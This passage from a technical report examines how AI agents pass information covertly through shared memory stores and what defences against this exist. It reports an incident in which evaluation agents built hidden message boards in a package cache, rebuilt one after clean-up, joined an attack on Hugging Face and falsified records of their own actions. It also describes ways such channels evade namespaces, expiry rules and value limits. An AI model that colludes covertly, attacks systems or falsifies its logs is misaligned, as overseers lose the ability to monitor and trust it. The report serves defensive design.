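Most of the variation came from whether the agents saved anything. In the first lab, the paired Gemini 3.7 Flash agents saved nothing in their 100 runs, and the Claude Sonnet 5 agents saved a value in only nine of 50. GPT-6 Astra's agents saved a value in every run. All the models that found another agent's entry were quick to read it. Across both labs, a listing showed an agent an entry it hadn't written in 501 runs, and the agent went on to read it in 493 of them.

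Abrahamsson and colleagues then repeated the test with both halves already in the store at the start. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had never reached the joint answer before, now reached it in all 50 runs in each lab. Claude Sonnet 5 reached it in 48 of 50 runs in one lab and all 50 in the other. A low score in the main test therefore doesn't show that a model would leave other agents' entries alone.

### A private store and a missing sentence

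To check that the shared store was the channel, the researchers gave each agent a private store with the same tools and instructions. With GPT-6 Astra, the agents had reached a correct joint answer in 49 of 50 runs in one lab and 47 of 50 in the other. With private stores, they reached none in 50 runs in either lab. They still saved their halves in every run and used the store more than before, but the partner's value never appeared.

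The standard prompt's ordinary instruction to "check your workspace again before submitting" also had a large effect. In both labs, a GPT-6 Astra agent read another agent's entry in 50 of 50 runs with the instruction and 1 of 50 without it.

This is mostly due to timing. Every paired agent listed the store's contents at its first step, when the store was still empty. With the instruction, 99 of 100 paired agents in the first lab and 97 of 100 in the second looked again after their partner had saved its half, but none did without it. GPT-6 Astra's agents also saved their halves less often, in 28 and 23 of the 50 runs.

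The effect was less consistent for the other two models in this test. For GPT-5.4 mini, reads fell from 33 to 11 of 50 runs in the first lab. The second lab found no effect, but it lost many runs to badly formatted replies. Claude Sonnet 5 rarely read another agent's entry with or without the instruction.

Leaving out such a sentence would be a weak safeguard. It worked here because all four agents started together with an empty store. An agent that starts later finds the earlier entries the first time it looks, as the agents with prefilled stores did.

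Abrahamsson and colleagues caution that they did not show that any agent intended to communicate. Agents saved their halves about as often in private stores as in shared ones, as one would expect if they were keeping notes for themselves. The researchers also searched the reasoning the first lab recorded in the main test. Of the 381 paired agents that read another agent's entry, only 21 explicitly mentioned another party, and none of the 100 GPT-6 Astra agents among them did.

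### The test as a 2-of-2 scheme

In secret-sharing terms, the joint answer is the payload and its two halves are the shares, with t = n = 2. With a private store, each paired agent has only one share, while a shared store puts both shares in each agent's exposure set. The paper doesn't discuss secret sharing, so this mapping is an inference.

The comparison fails on secrecy. The store held each half as plain text, under the name the partner's task used for it, so no agent had to recognise a share or extract it from a cover. Each half also reveals something about the answer. An agent that knows C_A is 39 knows the answer is a multiple of 39, and only 54 answers remain possible because the digits of a six-digit number add up to at most 54.

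In another version of the task, which is closer to real secret sharing, each half is the remainder of a number after division by 97, and the answer is the sum of the two remainders. If the agents had to add modulo 97 and remainders of 0 were possible, one half would reveal almost nothing about the answer. Abrahamsson and colleagues excluded 0 so that neither half could equal the answer. This made their measurement cleaner, but a dealer who excluded a slope of 0 from Shamir's scheme would weaken its secrecy in the same way.

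So the experiment tests whether pieces reach a reader that can combine them, but not whether the pieces are concealed. It most closely resembles the split payloads made of plain facts. Even compared with that case, the agents had unusual help, because each task told them which value was missing and what to call it. In the first lab, agents used a name from the task text in 396 of the 615 reads of another agent's entry.

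### The package cache in July 2026

Agents used the same kind of path on a far larger scale in July 2026, during OpenAI cybersecurity evaluations in which each agent should have worked alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the cache of a service for downloading software packages as a message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

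Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining the records. As they understand it, the package service was not designed to keep its users apart. Agents could see which packages others had fetched, and could leave messages with only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. More than 50 agents found the main board within a few hours.

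The board also let agents pass work to later ones. About ten hours after the board started, an agent arrived with the same task as the agent that created it, and the creator shared a file of its earlier research. Isolating concurrent agents from each other would not have stopped this if later agents could still open the same cache.

OpenAI's technical report traces the practice to training runs in May. One agent couldn't reach a file it needed, so it left a note in the package service asking other agents to upload the file. The next day, other agents began to find such notes. OpenAI had given the agents a shared credential for installing packages, and they used it to write and read the notes without exploiting any vulnerability.

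Staff saw parts of the problem before the attack. In late June, responders linked unusual network activity to an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. In early July, after the agents' activity made the service unavailable, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work and restricted the requests agents could make. It also rebuilt the service, which erased the message board.

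Evaluations resumed on 7 July. By the next day the agents had a new board, which used directory names instead of file contents. The clean-up had removed the old messages and restricted some requests, but agents could still leave something in the service that others could see.

According to OpenAI, the agents that built the new board had trained while the first one existed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to this model. A model may therefore still look for such a channel after its operator has emptied the store.

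According to OpenAI, these exchanges typically began when an agent left a note or file in an outside system, usually as a form of memory, and other agents noticed it and realised they could communicate there. Leaving the note resembles the note-taking in the arithmetic test. But in the incident many agents then addressed each other directly, so the intent to communicate was explicit.

The agents in this incident wrote readable messages, and there is no sign that anyone had split a payload. The incident does show how badly a designer could underestimate an exposure set. A designer who modelled each agent as isolated in its sandbox would have counted only that agent's own shares, even though the agent could read messages from more than a thousand others.

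### Separate stores and recorded authors

Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend treating every shared store as a communication channel. They advise giving each agent its own store unless the agents are meant to share, and dividing any shared store into separate *namespaces*, sections whose names and contents only their members can see. They also recommend logging who wrote each entry.

The private-store test supports separation, but its zeros follow from the design because the software gave agents no access to one another's entries. The harder task in practice is finding every store, including services like OpenAI's package cache. Separating users' memory is also not enough if an agent sends stored data elsewhere. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that data can still leak through tool calls even when each user's memory is isolated.

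Giving each small group its own namespace is a compromise between full sharing and isolation. Suppose 12 workers each write one share and are divided into four groups of three, each with its own namespace. If the threshold is four, no worker can rebuild the payload, because each can read only three shares. But a worker who can also open a second group's namespace can read six. It can also copy entries from one group to the other, which puts other workers over the threshold too. A designer therefore has to trace how shares can pass between groups through their members, as well as count the members in each group.

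Code can use a record of authors to calculate what each reader has received. Like the source lists described earlier, the record for a summary has to include all its sources. The record also has to identify who wrote the current value, since agents can overwrite each other's values.

Overwriting caused misleading results in an earlier replication that used the second lab's own instructions. GPT-5 nano read a value written by another agent in 17 of 50 runs. In most of those reads, the agent looked up a name it had used itself, such as "calc", and got a value that another agent had since saved under that name. Excluding such collisions left only two of the 17 runs.

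Abrahamsson and colleagues suggest removing the collisions and then using reads across agents as a warning signal. The signal takes little computation to extract from a log and suits stores that nobody meant to share. In a team's common memory, most useful reads cross from one agent to another, so the code should instead count how many distinct sources each reader has.

The software has to assign the author's name, because agents may choose misleading names. A credential shared by many agents doesn't show which one used it. The log must also be kept where agents can't alter it. In the July incident, agents looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

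### Entries with a fixed form

The fixed forms described earlier can also restrict what agents save, but the limit on bits has to apply to the total across everything a reader can open, including old entries. If each entry can carry 6 bits and agents save five entries a day, they could save enough bits for a 128-bit key by the fifth day.

The names of saved values need a fixed form too. When the second lab wrote its own instructions, it let agents choose names of up to 64 characters. A string of 64 random letters can carry about 300 bits, so restricting only the values would have left plenty of room for a hidden message. Assigning the names in code can avoid this.

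### Labels that last between tasks

The inherited labels described earlier protect a saved share only while they stay attached to it. If the store keeps the text but loses the label, the next day's reader sees what looks like an ordinary public entry.

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, designed a system that keeps the labels. In their example, an attacker puts the wrong bank account in an invoice. An agent saves the invoice's details on Monday, and on Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay it.

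As in CaMeL, a planning model writes a complete plan before any tool runs. Code then tracks the sensitivity and trust labels on each value through the plan and rejects the plan if a step breaks the policy. The system saves each resulting value with its labels and a short description. A later planning model sees only the description. When its plan retrieves the value, the original labels come back with it, so the code can block a payment to an account number that came from an untrusted source.

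For their test, Girrens and Wang divided the tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark also used for Fides, into series of two to five requests. All versions of the system ran on GPT-5.4 nano:

| What the planning model saw | Label checks | Successful attacks | Tasks done without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions and stored values | off | 0.6% | 65.9% |
| Descriptions only | off | 0.3% | 62.5% |
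| Descriptions only | on | 0.2% | 35.3% |

Attacks rarely succeeded even without label checks, so the test gives little evidence of how much protection persistent labels add. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the benchmark's attacks only weakly test threats that lie dormant in memory. The test shows much more clearly that the checks cut task completion, from 62.5% to 35.3%, mainly because they rejected plans that used outside data in a sensitive action.

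If a payload is labelled from the start and tracking is complete, persistent labels keep the shares computed from it restricted the next day as well. But these labels can't limit how shares are combined. Girrens and Wang note that a tool call passes their check exactly when each of its inputs would pass alone. Two shares labelled "public" therefore pass together, even if agents saved them in different weeks. To block such combinations, the system also needs a count of sources that lasts as long as the entries do.

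### Deleting entries after a week

A store can also delete old entries before enough of them accumulate to reconstruct the message. No published experiment appears to have tested such a rule against split payloads, so its effect has to be derived. Abrahamsson and colleagues mention another team's study in which agents shared a text store that decays, but that study examined the culture agents develop.

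Suppose agents save one share a day and the store keeps each share for seven days, counting the day it arrives, so it never holds more than seven shares. If the threshold is ten, an agent that starts with no shares and opens the store once can't rebuild the payload. In general, if r shares arrive each day and last d days, the store holds at most r × d shares, and the designer has to keep that number below the threshold t.

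The limit applies to the store, though, and a reader can hold more than the store does:

| What the reader does | Shares it has | Can it rebuild the payload with t = 10? |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the store on day 7 and keeps nothing | 1 to 7, then none | no |
| Keeps running from day 7 to day 9 and reads daily | 1 to 9 | no |
| Keeps running from day 7 to day 10 and reads daily | 1 to 10 | yes |
| Copies the store on day 7 and returns on day 10 | 1 to 10 | yes |

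An honest agent can defeat the expiry rule by accident. If it summarises the store on day 7 and saves the summary as a new entry, any part of the first share that the summary preserves lasts another week. Code can prevent this by making each derived entry expire with its oldest source. The same deadline has to apply to private notes, backups and old versions of files, and the system has to restart its agents often enough that their contexts don't become a longer-lasting copy.

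Expiry also depends on guesses about the dealer. If the dealer saves two shares a day, the store holds 14, and if the threshold is seven or less, an agent can collect enough shares in a single visit. OpenAI's clean-up in early July had the same effect as expiring every message at once, but agents had a new board by 8 July. Deleting entries can slow how quickly shares build up, but it doesn't close any of the paths between agents.

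### What the memory is for

How much these remedies interfere with agents' work depends on what the agents use the memory for. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (Pedada, Dhavala and Patil, 2026) describes a platform on which agents build dashboards and reports. Between sessions, the platform keeps task instructions, data descriptions, tool settings and output requirements, but discards the agent's reasoning, tool logs and temporary files.

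In a test with four public datasets, a user gave the formatting rules once and didn't repeat them in later sessions. Without memory, the agent completed none of 12 trials, which is unsurprising because it had no other way to learn the rules. It completed eight with the full transcript of the earlier session and all 12 with the selected information, which took about half as much input as the transcript. The difference between eight and 12 could be chance.

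In 24 business tasks where users could restate what they wanted, the agent completed 19 without memory, 17 with the full transcript and 23 with selective memory. These differences could be due to chance, but the average number of user messages fell from 4.3 without memory to 1.4 with selective memory.

Discarding the agents' reasoning and logs didn't reduce task completion. This is encouraging for a designer worried about shares, because it leaves less agent-written text for later readers. But the remaining information could still contain a share. Task instructions are free text, and the data descriptions include sample rows, so a share planted in a data file could end up in a later agent's context. The platform also keeps earlier versions of each dashboard or report.

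A strict expiry rule would remove much of the benefit. For example, an analyst uses the platform to regenerate a dashboard every week according to eight to 12 formatting rules. If entries lasted six days, the analyst would have to restate the rules each time. A designer could instead keep human-written instructions for as long as they are needed and delete the agents' own notes quickly.

Restricting who can write to a shared workspace also helps. On the platform, owners and editors can change a shared workspace, while viewers can load it and ask questions but can't alter the original. If only one trusted person can change a workspace, any number of agents can read it without being able to use it to pass messages to each other.

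Some tasks, such as the arithmetic test, require agents to pass results to each other. Each paired agent in that test needed a single number between 1 and 54, which is less than 6 bits of information. A program could deliver that number to the partner and nothing else. The runs with prefilled stores come close to this, since software supplied the two halves, and all four models tested that way reached the joint answer in at least 48 of 50 runs in the first lab. But a designer can arrange such a delivery only for exchanges known in advance, and teams often set up shared memory because they can't predict which results another agent will need.
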